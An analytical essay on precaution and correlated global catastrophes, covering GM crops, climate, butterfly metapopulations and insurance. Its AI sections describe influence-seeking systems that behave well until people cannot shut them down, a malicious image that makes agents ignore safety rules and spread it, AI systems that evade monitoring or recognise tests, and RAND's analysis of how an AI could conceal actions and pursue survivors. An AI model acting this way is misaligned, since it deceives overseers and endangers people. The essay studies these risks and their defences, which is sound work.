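Suppose, with invented numbers, that humanity faces a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of extinction from asteroids. A new defence would remove that risk, but its possible misuse would create a 0.01 per cent yearly chance of extinction. A rule based only on the risks of new actions would forbid the defence. Yet building it would cut the chance of extinction over a thousand years from 63 per cent to about 10 per cent.

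Critics have made a similar point about GM crops, which might prevent hunger. Taleb and colleagues call this argument deceitful and compare it to urging people to escape poverty by playing Russian roulette. They blame hunger mainly on bad policy, and say that the corn the US turns into fuel could feed two thirds of a billion people. They also note that people can get vitamin A without "golden rice", a variety modified to supply a precursor of the vitamin.

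This is a good reply where a safer remedy exists and people will use it. It doesn't help with the asteroids, where both choices carry a risk of ruin. For cases like that, Taleb and colleagues generally prefer removing the source of a threat to adding a new intervention, because interventions have unexpected effects, but nobody can remove the source of an asteroid.

In climate policy, it can be hard to tell which choice is the cautious one. Taleb and colleagues argue that doubts about climate models should make people more careful, because greater uncertainty makes very bad outcomes more likely as well as very good ones. The climate scientist Judith Curry applied their framework and reached the opposite conclusion. She argued that warming is a collection of regional risks with winners and losers rather than a threat of ruin, and that rapid emissions cuts could themselves do serious harm.

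She is right that a global harm need not be ruin. But calling the risks regional doesn't show that they will stay separate. Warming affects every region, so it could cause crops to fail in several at once, leaving fewer places able to send food.

### How bad is forever?

Treating ruin as infinitely bad makes it impossible to compare risks of ruin by their expected losses. A one-in-ten chance and a one-in-a-trillion chance both have an infinite expected loss, so the calculation gives no reason to prefer the smaller one. A government could instead minimise the chance of ruin and consider other benefits only to break ties. It would then have to sacrifice any amount of health and wealth to reduce that chance by even one in a trillion.

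Permanence alone can't make a harm infinite, either. Sunstein points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008) that every loss is irreversible in one sense. Someone who plays tennis instead of working never gets the afternoon back. Taleb and colleagues limit their claim to the complete destruction of a system or of an "irreplaceable aspect" of one, but an obscure beetle species might count as irreplaceable.

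Another reason to doubt that the loss is infinite is that humanity's expected future is finite as long as the yearly risk of ruin from other causes never falls below some fixed level above zero, however low. If that risk were a constant 0.1 per cent, humanity would last about another thousand years on average. A new technology with a one-off 1 per cent chance of ruin would shorten that average by ten years. That is an enormous loss, but people could still compare it with the technology's benefits. If the technology also halved the yearly risk from other causes, it would be well worth having.

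### Which class do modified crops belong in?

The biologist Trevor Charles reviewed the argument and asked for evidence. He said that nobody had reported harm to human health from the process of genetic modification, that farmers grow monocultures without it, and that the right comparison was with modern breeding programmes, not ancestral farming.

Taleb and colleagues answered in *Response to review by Trevor Charles* (2014) that the point of their principle is to act before there is evidence of harm. They called many of Charles's requests examples of the "carpenter fallacy", since people who want to understand the odds at roulette ask a probability expert, not the carpenter who built the wheel. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2015) liked this reply and was generally sympathetic to Taleb, but added that he wasn't saying Charles was wrong.

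Biologists are still needed to judge whether a gene spreads and whether it does damage when it arrives. In *Reflections on the Comments About Our Nonnaïve Precautionary Principle*, the group says it would accept an argument that harm in a particular field is thin-tailed or can't affect the whole system. Links between ecosystems aren't enough to produce a cascade, because each failure must also cause more than one other on average. The University of Georgia's Parrott Lab accuses the group of ignoring such biological constraints. David Ropeik, whom the Genetic Literacy Project quotes in *David Ropeik views Nassim Taleb's odd views on GMOs*, says none of the studies the group cites points to ruin as the group defines it.

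Taleb and colleagues offer mixed evidence about methods of modification. They cite a 2004 report by the US National Academy of Sciences that ranked twelve ways of changing a crop by how likely they were to have unintended effects. Three of the four riskiest were forms of genetic engineering. But the riskiest was mutation breeding, which exposes plants to radiation or chemicals, and one form of engineering ranked as safer than ordinary crosses between closely related species. Taleb and colleagues say the ranking concerned genetic effects, whereas they are more worried about effects on whole organisms and ecosystems.

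The corn blight of 1970 supports Charles's point about modern breeding, because seed companies had spread the flaw nationwide before plants could be genetically engineered, and local experience didn't eliminate it in time. Taleb and colleagues do accept that monoculture is dangerous with any kind of crop. On that view, a conventional variety grown in most of the world's fields may deserve more suspicion than a modified one grown in a few.

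### Sunstein's narrower principle

Sunstein objects to a general precautionary principle, but in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006) he argues for guarding against worst-case scenarios for three reasons. People sometimes underestimate the expected loss from a catastrophe. Politicians tend to delay because the costs of precautions come now and the benefits much later. And sometimes nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes, which economists call Knightian uncertainty.

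None of these reasons requires an infinite loss. The first only requires calculating expected value correctly. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people has an expected toll of 8,000 deaths. In *Averting Catastrophe*, Sunstein suggests that when probabilities are unknown, officials may need the "maximin" rule, choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin can't help if every option has the same worst outcome, as with the asteroid defence, where extinction is possible with or without it.

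Sunstein applies the idea of an option, borrowed from finance, to irreversible harms. Suppose that releasing a new organism would bring benefits worth $15 billion but has a 10 per cent chance of causing $100 billion in permanent damage. Releasing it now has an expected value of $5 billion. If a contained trial could first show whether it is harmful, the government would release it only if it was safe, and the expected value would be $13.5 billion. The trial is therefore worth up to $8.5 billion, even though it will probably find nothing wrong. Its value depends on keeping the organism contained, because an escape would remove the option of not releasing it.

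### A stricter standard

There is a strong case for treating harms that spread and cannot be reversed more strictly, even if the losses are finite. A civilisation that wants a 99 per cent chance of surviving for a thousand years can accept a total risk of ruin of about 1 in 100,000 per year. If that risk is divided equally among ten technologies, each can add only about 1 in a million per year. Ordinary safety rules can allow much higher risks because the survivors of a local accident can repair the damage and change the rules.

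No safety record could show that a technology meets this standard. To be 95 per cent confident that a yearly risk is below one in a million, people would need about three million years without a disaster. A developer would instead have to explain what would stop the harm from spreading, or how people would recover if it did.

It is much harder to decide which technologies should face this test. If any doubt is enough, almost every new technology qualifies and the rule becomes paralysing again. If regulators wait for proof that a harm can spread everywhere, it may already have done so. They could reasonably ask for a plausible mechanism by which the harm would spread and become permanent, although experts may disagree about that too, as they do about AI. An engineered virus that passes easily between people would meet this condition, but a single nuclear power station would not. Regulators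 would need to judge modified crops gene by gene. A gene that protects plants from a weedkiller gives them little advantage where nobody sprays that weedkiller, while one that protects them from insects might help them almost anywhere.

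## Whether AI failures could add up to a global catastrophe

People who worry about advanced AI do describe ways in which its harms could spread and become permanent. Their case rests on an argument with four steps:

1. Humanity lives in many places and in many different ways.
2. Independent local disasters would therefore almost never destroy it.
3. So most of the risk of a global catastrophe lies in events that can reach everywhere.
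4. Advanced AI could give a disaster that reach.

If all four are right, advanced AI adds to the risk of a global catastrophe, provided the disaster is also severe and people fail to stop it.

### How much protection comes from being spread out

Suppose the world consists of twenty regions, each with a 5 per cent chance of collapsing in any given decade. If the collapses are independent, the chance that ten or more happen in the same decade is about 1 in 88 million. A common cause with a 1 in a million chance per decade of bringing down every region would be about 88 times as likely to cause at least ten collapses.

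The argument works best for extinction and the worldwide collapse of civilisation. It is weaker for lesser disasters, because the loss of one very large country would meet the usual threshold for a global catastrophe, and a war or famine could cause that without spreading worldwide.

The world's regions may also be less independent of one another than they look. *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues, 2025) points out that early research on catastrophes concentrated on hazards, such as asteroids, and neglected how vulnerable the world is to them. Trade and travel help regions survive small shocks but can also spread large ones. The paper borrows an analogy from other researchers. If a hundred ladders leaning against a wall are tied together, each is less likely to fall, but if they do fall, they all fall at once.

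David Manheim (2020) suggests in *The Fragile World Hypothesis* that if technology keeps developing indefinitely, civilisation will become so fragile that a shock big enough to bring it down is almost certain to come. A farm once needed a family, a blacksmith and some draught animals, and it could often borrow from its neighbours. A modern farm may also need satellites, computer chips and remote servers. A system that needs ten parts, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of failing, fails 9.6 per cent of the time, and one that needs a hundred such parts fails 63 per cent of the time.

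Manheim accepts that uncorrelated failures of whole systems would almost never coincide, so his hypothesis requires failures to become larger or more correlated. He has some evidence that firms share more suppliers than they realise. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, carmakers discovered that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from a single factory, which the tsunami had shut down.

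A pigment shortage is far less serious than the end of civilisation. Manheim also lists developments that would refute his hypothesis. Engineers might find technologies that are both efficient and robust, society might become rich enough to afford plenty of spare capacity, or people might get better at finding weak points before they fail. AI could help find them.

### From a local start to the last survivors

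Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, divide the path to extinction into three stages. A disaster has to start, grow to a global scale and then reach the survivors. People can defend themselves at each stage, through prevention, response and resilience. Let c be the chance that prevention fails, g the chance that the disaster then becomes global, and e the chance that a global disaster then causes extinction. The chance of extinction is

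$$p = c \times g \times e$$

If c is 20 per cent, g is 10 per cent and e is 1 per cent, p is 1 in 5,000. Halving any of the three halves p, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise strengthening the defence for whichever is easiest to halve. A large asteroid would almost certainly cause global damage if it hit, so money is better spent on deflecting it or securing food supplies than on trying to contain the damage.

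The formula resembles the one for independent safeguards, but g and e are each the chance that a defence fails given that the earlier ones have failed. This matters if one cause weakens several defences. Suppose each defence has a 1 per cent chance of failing in a peaceful year and a 10 per cent chance in a war year, and one year in ten is a war year. Each defence then fails 1.9 per cent of the time on average. Multiplying the three averages gives a yearly risk of about 1 in 146,000, but the true risk is about 1 in 9,900, because nearly all of it comes from war years. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call such conditions risk factors. A regional war that doesn't itself threaten extinction might still make it harder for governments to cooperate against something that does.

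A disaster can become global by being enormous from the start, like an asteroid strike, by spreading step by step, like an epidemic, or by growing suddenly because a few people control something powerful, such as nuclear weapons. To then kill everyone directly, it must be present everywhere, travel with people wherever they go, or involve someone who seeks out the survivors. It could also reach everyone by chance, but Cotton-Barratt and colleagues set this possibility aside as too unlikely. Extinction could also come indirectly, if the disaster ruined the environment or destroyed an ability that people need in the long run.

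AI might cause harm on a global scale through a shared flaw, an accumulation of smaller harms, or deliberate action by an AI system. The table applies the three stages to each. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues discuss an example like the one in the last row.

| Route | How it starts | How it becomes global | How it could be final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared flaw | A rare crisis exposes the flaw | Many systems fail together | People can't regain control or rebuild |
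| Accumulated harm | Many separate uses of AI do damage | Each harm makes the others worse | Society loses the ability to recover |
| Deliberate action | A system develops in a way nobody foresaw | It gains power quickly | It pursues the survivors |

### A flaw that appears everywhere at once

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano imagines a world in which AI systems run companies, enforce laws and operate armies. Developers train these systems by keeping whatever performs well. A system that sought influence would also perform well, because being useful is a good way to gain influence. Developers might therefore keep such systems, unable to tell them apart from the rest.

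AI systems would have a strong reason to cooperate while people could still shut them down. Christiano worries about a later time when people "could not recover from a correlated automation failure". A war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack might then create conditions unlike anything in the systems' training. Some would malfunction, making conditions even less familiar for the others and causing more to fail. Systems that had been cooperating only because people could shut them down would all lose that reason at the same time.

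The crisis in this story is a common cause, and the spreading malfunctions are a cascade. The influence-seeking systems also all behave well until people can no longer stop them, so their failures coincide at the worst possible time, even if they never communicate with each other.

Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, explain why many AI agents may share flaws. Few organisations can afford to train a leading model, so a small number of similar models may come to power most agents. They also warn that a system can work as intended by itself and still contribute to serious harm across a network. In a small experiment, they had a language model rewrite 100 news articles repeatedly in different styles and answer factual questions about the articles after each rewrite. The share of correct answers fell from about 96 per cent to under 60 per cent by the eighth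 rewrite. Each rewrite lost on average only about 6 per cent of the remaining correct answers, which a person checking a single rewrite could easily miss.

Agents can also spread an attack to each other. Hammond and colleagues describe a study of simulated networks of up to a million agents, in which a single malicious image could make agents ignore their safety rules and pass the image on. The number of steps needed to compromise a whole network grew only with the logarithm of its size. If the number of compromised agents doubled at each step, for example, the attack would reach a million agents in about 20 steps and a billion in about 30.

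### Staggered releases and rival systems

Companies can limit shared flaws by releasing a new model to a few users first. Hammond and colleagues suggest this gradual deployment, along with using more varied models and watching for agents that behave alike. Gradual deployment works well against flaws that appear quickly. If CrowdStrike had sent its faulty update to a thousand computers first, the crashes would have revealed the problem before the update reached millions.

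Staggering releases works less well against the flaws that Christiano describes. If a flaw appears only in a crisis that comes once in fifty years, a two-year rollout has a 96 per cent chance of finishing before anyone sees it. Staggering still helps if the flaw is new, because some users will be running older versions when the crisis comes.

Competition between developers might also make AI systems less likely to fail together. Hammond and colleagues note that newer companies such as DeepSeek have built leading models at lower cost, which weakens the case that a handful of firms will supply everyone. Models from different companies do give many of the same wrong answers on test questions, but those results don't show whether the models would fail together in a war or a blackout, or whether systems seeking influence would help or obstruct one another.

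In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch argues that rivalry can itself push every system in the same direction. In his story, companies hand more and more decisions to AI to avoid falling behind their competitors. The automated companies trade mainly with one another, and countries that impose strict rules on them lose business to more lenient countries. People get cheap goods for years, but the companies eventually use up farmland, drinking water and other things that humans need and machines don't. Shutting down one company wouldn't help, because another would take its place.

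Critch's story shows why having many developers isn't enough protection if they all face the same pressure. The story also depends on governments failing to act together even as the means of survival disappear. Governments are often slow to cooperate, but years of worsening shortages would give them reason to do so. Critch doesn't estimate how likely they are to fail.

Christiano also argues that if people fix small failures promptly, they may never get a clear warning in the form of a medium-sized failure that would persuade them to take expensive precautions. Manheim argues similarly that, for technology in general, moderate spending on safety makes failures rarer, so systems have longer to become complex and interconnected before one fails. Both arguments assume that the repairs leave the underlying flaw in place, but often they don't, since engineers who trace a small failure to its cause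 may remove the larger danger too.

Whether people could recover from the catastrophe Christiano describes depends on whether they or the AI systems have more force. A reader commented that his scenarios tacitly involve AI-controlled armies that people could not defeat. Without such armies, people could probably switch off the failed systems and start again, though with heavy losses. Christiano says that he doesn't know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems, and that any precise vision of catastrophe is bound to be highly unlikely.

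### Smaller harms that accumulate

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two hypotheses. On the decisive hypothesis, an existential catastrophe would be an abrupt event, such as a superintelligent system taking over. On the accumulative hypothesis, many less severe disruptions would gradually weaken society until a further event caused an irreversible collapse.

She illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with a scenario set in 2040. Fake videos and targeted propaganda have made public debate almost impossible. Criminals break into networked household devices, governments watch their citizens constantly, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and people who no longer trust any source of information can't agree on what to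 do. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

None of the earlier harms would destroy civilisation alone, but together they could make it less able to survive shocks. Suppose that a healthy society would collapse only under a once-in-a-thousand-years shock, while a weakened one would collapse under a once-in-fifty-years shock. The chance of collapse within thirty years then rises from 3 per cent to 45 per cent, even though shocks are no more common. If the same distrust and unemployment affect every country, their weaknesses are also correlated, so many could collapse in one bad year.

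Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites COVID-19, which spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. Her example supports the claim that harm can now become global quickly, but it is poor evidence that the harm would be permanent. Economies and supply chains recovered, partly because countries could share vaccines and scientific results through the same connections that had spread the disease.

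Her scenario also relies on a large final shock rather than a modest one. A coordinated attack on power grids across three continents would be a global shock even for a healthy society, and someone would have to plan it. A better test of the hypothesis would be a society that has absorbed years of AI-related harm and then breaks down after an ordinary recession or storm.

Slow harms also give people time to adapt by passing laws, changing jobs, abandoning unreliable sources and replacing equipment that keeps failing. Adaptation is least reliable when a harm is hard to notice or when those who could fix it profit from it. Kasirzadeh therefore wants regulators to monitor how harms in different areas combine, much as financial regulators watch for systemic risk. Regulators could learn something just by measuring whether countries are taking longer to recover from similar shocks, even if the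 combined effects are too complex to predict, as critics might say.

### Failures that coincide on purpose

Being spread out protects humanity better against failures that coincide by chance than against failures that someone causes deliberately. If twenty regions each have a separate defence, and an attacker has a 5 per cent chance of breaking one on each attempt, an attacker who gets one attempt at each has about a 1 in 100 trillion trillion chance of breaking them all. But if the attacker can keep trying, and each broken defence stays broken, breaking them all takes about 20 attempts per region on average, or 400 altogether.

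The plan depends on secrecy. If any exposure ends it and each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of being exposed, the attacker succeeds about 2.5 per cent of the time. If that chance is 5 per cent, the attacker succeeds less than once in a million times. A modest improvement in detection can therefore reduce the risk far more than one would expect from multiplying the number of defences.

A capable AI system with a harmful goal could deliberately try to harm everyone. It might also anticipate people's plans for survival, which an asteroid or virus cannot do. That is why Cotton-Barratt and colleagues treat deliberate action as a separate way for a disaster to become global.

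In 2025 the research organisation RAND published a study of how an AI system might try to cause human extinction. Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, summarises the findings in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed. The researchers asked only whether an AI system could kill everyone, not whether it would want to.

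They concluded that nuclear weapons would probably not be enough. Even if an AI system launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, some people would survive the explosions, the radiation and the nuclear winter. Diseases were a more plausible threat, but a pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. Engineered diseases might be deadlier still, but the AI system would also have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. The third threat was industrial production of greenhouse gases much more potent than carbon dioxide. Large enough quantities could make the whole Earth uninhabitable, though an AI system would have to hide the production from international monitors.

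To cause human extinction, an AI system would need four things: the goal of doing so, control of the necessary physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help and to hide its actions, and the ability to keep operating after society collapsed. Vermeer says that none of the team's extinction scenarios could happen by accident. He adds that developers might unintentionally create a system with all four, so a deliberate attack could still begin with a human mistake.

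RAND's findings weaken the claim that shared flaws or accumulated harms would lead directly to extinction, since neither involves anyone pursuing the last survivors. They are much weaker evidence against a global catastrophe. Vermeer's team considered only the death of every human, and he describes the nuclear war that it judged humanity could survive as "cataclysmic". The study would also exclude a civilisation that collapsed and never recovered, although that would be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition.

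Vermeer discusses the three threats one at a time. An attacker might combine them, but even that might not kill everyone. If a nuclear war killed nine tenths of humanity and a disease then killed 99.99 per cent of the survivors, about 80,000 people would remain. There might be more, because remote communities would be among the most likely to escape both. But an attacker that knew this could target those communities, so the estimate is more reassuring about accidents than about deliberate attacks.

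### What evidence would help

No global AI catastrophe has happened yet, so nobody can calculate the probability of one from past cases, and the absence of one so far is only weak evidence that the risk is low. Suppose one person puts the yearly risk at 1 per cent and another puts it at 0.01 per cent. Ten years without a catastrophe has a 90 per cent chance if the first is right and a 99.9 per cent chance if the second is. Someone who initially thought the two estimates equally likely should, after those ten years, give the lower estimate only about a 52 per cent chance of being right.

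Estimates of extinction risk depend heavily on judgement. Vermeer notes that forecasters often put the chance that AI will cause extinction by 2100 at between 0 and 10 per cent, but his team doubted that such predictions were much use to policymakers. Kasirzadeh warns that statistical methods need data that are scarce for unprecedented events. With so little data, researchers also can't show that joint failures are negligible.

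Tests of the separate steps could be much more informative. Suppose the pessimist expects different companies' AI systems to fail together in half of all simulated crises, and the optimist expects this in only 5 per cent. Someone who began with even odds between the two views would be 91 per cent confident in the pessimist's after a single joint failure. Ten simulations without one would instead put the odds at about 600 to 1 against the pessimist's view. These results would show only whether the systems fail together in simulations, but that is one of the points on which the two sides disagree.

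| Question | Evidence for more concern | Evidence for less concern |
|---|---|---|
| Do AI systems share rare flaws? | Rival companies' systems fail together in simulated wars and blackouts | They fail at different times, or hand control back to people safely |
| Do smaller harms accumulate? | Countries that rely more on AI take longer to recover from similar shocks | Recovery times stay the same or fall |
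| Could an AI system carry out a hidden plan? | Systems evade monitoring over long tasks and gain access they weren't given | Monitors reliably catch sabotage that testers have planted |
| Could people recover? | Essential services can't run without AI, even for a few days | Staff can restore them by hand after a long interruption |

Tests for hidden plans are the hardest to interpret. A system that can recognise a test might behave well during it and badly afterwards, so passing is weaker evidence than failing. Tests of recovery don't have this problem, because they depend on what people can do without the system. A power company could disconnect the AI from part of its grid for a weekend and see whether its engineers can keep the power running.

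## Keeping parts separate and different, and what it costs

A system recovers more easily if some part of it has escaped the damage. For example, the Glanville fritillary butterfly lives in thousands of dry meadows on Finland's Åland Islands. The butterflies in any one meadow often die out, and others from nearby meadows later resettle it. Ecologists call such a network of small populations a metapopulation.

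A species of butterfly might live in five meadows, each with a 10 per cent chance of losing its butterflies in any given year. If the losses are independent and survivors refill every empty meadow by the next year, all five meadows lose their butterflies in the same year only about once in 100,000 years. Without resettlement, the last butterfly would be gone after about 22 years on average. If there is also a 1 per cent chance each year of a drought that kills the butterflies in every meadow, the species lasts only about a century on average, even with resettlement, and having five thousand meadows instead of five wouldn't help.

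Resettlement also has to be fast enough. In the simplest model, which the ecologist Richard Levins proposed, each population dies out at a yearly rate e and would found c new ones a year if all the other meadows were empty. The share of meadows with butterflies then settles at

$$1-\frac{e}{c}$$

If e is 0.1 and c is 0.4, three quarters of the meadows have butterflies at any time. If c is less than e, each population founds fewer than one other on average before it dies, and the species disappears. The ratio c/e works like R in a cascade, except that here a value above one lets the species survive.

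Every autumn, field assistants on Åland count the winter nests of Glanville fritillary caterpillars. *Long-term metapopulation study of the Glanville fritillary butterfly (Melitaea cinxia)* (Ojanen, Nieminen and colleagues, 2013) found no long-term change in the total population, but the meadows increasingly had good and bad years together, so the total rose and fell more sharply. *Metapopulation dynamics in a changing climate* (Kahilainen, van Nouhuys and colleagues, 2018) compared 23 years of counts with weather records and found that the weather in different parts of the islands had become more alike over the same period. Neither the butterflies' movements nor a parasitic wasp showed a matching trend. Shared weather is the best explanation so far, though the two trends rising together doesn't prove that the weather caused the change in the butterflies.

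Butterflies that move between meadows repopulate empty ones, but too much movement makes all the populations rise and fall together. *Synchronous population dynamics in California butterflies explained by climatic forcing* notes that this can make lost populations harder to replace.

### Refuges for humanity

In *Mitigating x-risk through modularity* ("x-risk" means existential risk), Toby Newberry asks whether humanity could survive as the butterflies do. People would have to live in groups whose disasters were less correlated, and survivors would have to resettle lost areas faster than new areas collapsed. The chance of disaster in each place could stay the same.

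Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, among others, have recommended settling space for this reason. Newberry doubts that it would be good value in the near future. A colony on Mars would protect humanity only if it could survive without supplies from Earth, and a self-sufficient settlement in Antarctica might give similar protection for much less money.

He suggests starting with a particular threat and asking what kind of city would survive it. A city designed to survive pandemics would let in few people or goods, produce its own food and earn money from something like software. A city designed to survive nuclear war could have open borders but would need food that grows without sunlight, because smoke might block the sun for years. The same food supply would help after an asteroid strike or a huge volcanic eruption.

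Many cheap refuges might work better than one expensive one. If ten towns each had an independent 30 per cent chance of surviving a catastrophe, the chance that at least one survived would be 97 per cent, higher than for a single refuge with a 90 per cent chance. But if all ten copied the same plan, and that plan had a 70 per cent chance of being useless, ten towns would be no better than one. Refuges also need residents, and few people would move to Antarctica without a good job there.

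Newberry expects refuges to give little protection against an AI system with hostile goals, a nearby exploding star, or "vacuum collapse", a hypothetical change in empty space that would destroy everything as it spread. He considers whether people could escape the AI on a spacecraft that is too fast to catch or that looks like an asteroid, but thinks both options would be costly and unreliable. Any who escaped might never be able to resettle Earth. RAND similarly found that humanity's wide distribution protects it less against an enemy that looks for survivors.

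### Separation and difference

Separating parts stops harm from spreading between them, but two unconnected hospitals can still fail together if they run the same faulty software. Making parts different stops the same flaw from existing in all of them. Hospitals with different software can still fail together, though, if one closes and sends the other more patients than it can treat.

| Measure | What it provides | When it fails |
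|---|---|---|
| Releasing updates in stages | Separation in time | The flaw appears only after everyone has the update |
| Circuit breakers | Separation | People rush to act before the breaker does |
| Manual fallbacks | Difference | Staff have forgotten how to do the work |
| Varied suppliers | Difference | The suppliers all depend on the same thing |
| Randomised decisions | Difference | Every option has the same flaw |
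| Training models on separate data | Difference | All the data leave out the same cases |

A household circuit breaker cuts the current before a faulty kettle can start a fire. Stock exchanges use the same name for rules that halt trading after prices fall sharply. In January 2016 China introduced one that paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5 per cent fall and closed the market for the day after a 7 per cent fall. It closed the market on two of its first four days, and the regulator then suspended it. One explanation is that investors hurried to sell before the market closed, so the rule gave them all a reason to sell at the same moment.

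Randomness can keep identical systems from acting together. If two computers on a shared cable transmit at once, both messages fail. Each computer then waits a random time before trying again, because equal waits would cause another collision.

Employers that share a hiring algorithm could do something similar. Suppose ten employers all reject an applicant whose score is just below the cut-off. If each instead held its own lottery that gave borderline applicants a one-in-five chance of an interview, the applicant would have an 89 per cent chance of getting at least one. The employers would lose some accuracy, but not much if the algorithm can barely tell borderline applicants apart. What people randomise also matters. In Kohli's simulated market, varying the risk rules reduced panic selling, but adding noise to the agents' opinions didn't.

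### Training models to make different mistakes

Gathering separate data for every model is expensive. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) ask whether a developer with one dataset can train several accurate models that rarely all get the same case wrong.

Training usually involves random choices as well as data. Training another model with new random choices will often avoid a mistake that came from an unlucky choice, but if the mistake came from the data, a new model trained on the same data will probably repeat it.

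Their main result concerns "replicable" training methods. With the same random choices, such a method almost always gives the same answer to a question even if the developer uses a different sample of data. Let s be the chance that the two answers differ, and q the chance that a single model gets a particular case wrong, which must be below one half. For at least a share 1 − √s of possible samples, the chance that k models trained on the same sample all get the case wrong is at most

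$$(2q+\sqrt{s})^k$$

If q is 5 per cent and s is 1 per cent, five models trained on one of these samples all fail together at most once in about 3,100 attempts. Although the method is designed for consistency, it produces variety because the sample hardly affects the answer. The random choices must therefore largely determine it, and those are independent from one model to the next.

This result is weaker than it looks, because it leaves out up to a tenth of the possible samples, on which all five models might fail together. Averaged over every sample, the theorem guarantees only that they fail together at most about 4.4 per cent of the time, hardly better than one model's 5 per cent failure rate. Lowering s would improve the guarantee, but under the paper's bounds, cutting s to a tenth of its value would take roughly 80 to 1,000 times as much data.

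Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend giving each model its own data, unless the developer needs a replicable method for some other reason. With five times as much data, a developer could train five models whose errors on a given case were independent. If each model had an error rate of 5 per cent, all five would fail together about once in 3.2 million attempts.

No training method can fully make up for missing data. Suppose one applicant in a thousand belongs to a group whose good candidates look different from everyone else's. A sample of 1,000 people has a 37 per cent chance of including nobody from that group, compared with 0.7 per cent for a sample of 5,000. Every model trained on a sample that misses the group may reject its members. Cohen and colleagues prove that in the worst case the need for more data is unavoidable.

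Their results are proofs about yes-or-no decisions and may not apply to systems that write text. A shared foundation model is another source of correlation. Suppose half of all foundation models lead to a 10 per cent error rate on some case and the other half lead to no errors. Five products built on one randomly chosen model would then all fail 16 times as often as five products built on separately chosen models.

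### Suppliers that only look independent

On 23 November 2026, Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen published *The AI resilience challenge*, a report on how AI failures could affect many companies together. *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together* (Cueto, 2026) describes how the report distinguishes concentration from correlation. Concentration means companies rely on the same provider, model or infrastructure, so one breakdown stops them all. Correlation, in the report's narrower sense, means separate systems make similar mistakes because they have similar data, designs or ways of deciding.

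Concentration is easier to notice than separate systems making the same mistake, because an outage has an obvious source. If two banks' separate AI systems both turn down the same kind of good borrower, there is no outage, and the first sign may be similar complaints or lawsuits at unconnected companies.

The report sorts risks into four zones by how well people understand them and how far the losses could spread. A chatbot that quotes one customer the wrong price would belong in the mildest zone, which ordinary insurance can cover. The second zone includes failures that have a clear cause but affect many companies, such as an outage at a big provider. The third includes errors so hard to trace that nobody knows who is liable. The fourth includes systemic risks whose causes and size people can hardly estimate in advance.

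The researchers based the report on 50 interviews, 36 of them with Zurich's own executives. Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) points out that they didn't measure how often AI systems fail together. Netzwoche's *HSG und Zurich warnen vor schwer erkennbaren KI-Risiken* (2026) adds that they gave no probabilities for the four zones. The report is good evidence of what worries a large insurer, but there is better evidence that the worry is justified in the tests by Kim and colleagues, who found different companies' models choosing the same wrong answers.

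Zurich advises companies to find out what their suppliers depend on, because a backup service may run on the same model as the main one. It also recommends testing whether staff can override an AI system, switch to another or keep essential work going without AI.

### Why insurers worry

Selling policies in many regions protects an insurer against hurricanes, but a flaw in a widely used AI model could cause claims in Florida and Japan on the same day. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re gives a similar warning in a white paper, which Insurance Business covered in *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*.

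Past claims are also a poor guide to such losses, because rare events seldom show up in a short record. A report by Lockton Re and Armilla, quoted in Asia Insurance Review, calls loss histories and other standard tools unreliable for systemic AI risk.

Demand for insurance against AI risks is high. More than 90 per cent of businesses surveyed by the Geneva Association, an insurance research body, thought they needed it. Interest was greater among firms that used generative AI heavily or had already had a serious incident, so the most eager buyers may also be the most likely to claim.

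Zurich's report suggests watching for higher premiums, lower limits and new exclusions as early signs that AI risks are becoming unmanageable. So far the signs are mild. Cueto cites an August Reuters report that insurers including QBE and Beazley were mostly clarifying how their existing cyber policies apply to AI.

Covering very large losses may require schemes that combine public and private money, as some countries have for terrorism and natural disasters. These schemes spread the cost but don't make the failures less correlated, and cheap public cover could encourage companies to keep using the same systems. Insurers could instead charge less to customers whose backups differ from everyone else's, which would give a company a reason to pay for variety that mostly protects others.

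### What it costs

Separate parts can't share their reserves. Suppose each of five regions needs 100 tonnes of spare grain to get through all but its worst years. If their harvests vary independently and follow bell curves, a shared store of about 224 tonnes is as safe as five stores totalling 500 tonnes, because good harvests in some regions partly offset bad ones in others. If the harvests always fail together, the shared store also needs 500 tonnes. Keeping reserves apart therefore wastes the most grain when the regions' risks are independent.

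Separation also gives up economies of scale. In some industries, each doubling of output cuts the cost of an item by about a fifth. At that rate, dividing one factory's production equally among eight factories would nearly double the cost of each item. An AI company that trains five different models instead of one must either spend more or make each model worse.

Variety makes repairs slower. If a hundred hospitals run the same program, one fix works for all of them, but if they run ten programs with different flaws, ten teams have to find and fix them. Southwest Airlines flies only Boeing 737s, which simplifies training, spare parts and maintenance. It also leaves the airline exposed to a problem with that model. In March 2019, regulators grounded the newest version, the 737 MAX, and Southwest had 34 of them. Even the small differences between versions helped, because the airline could still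 fly its older 737s.

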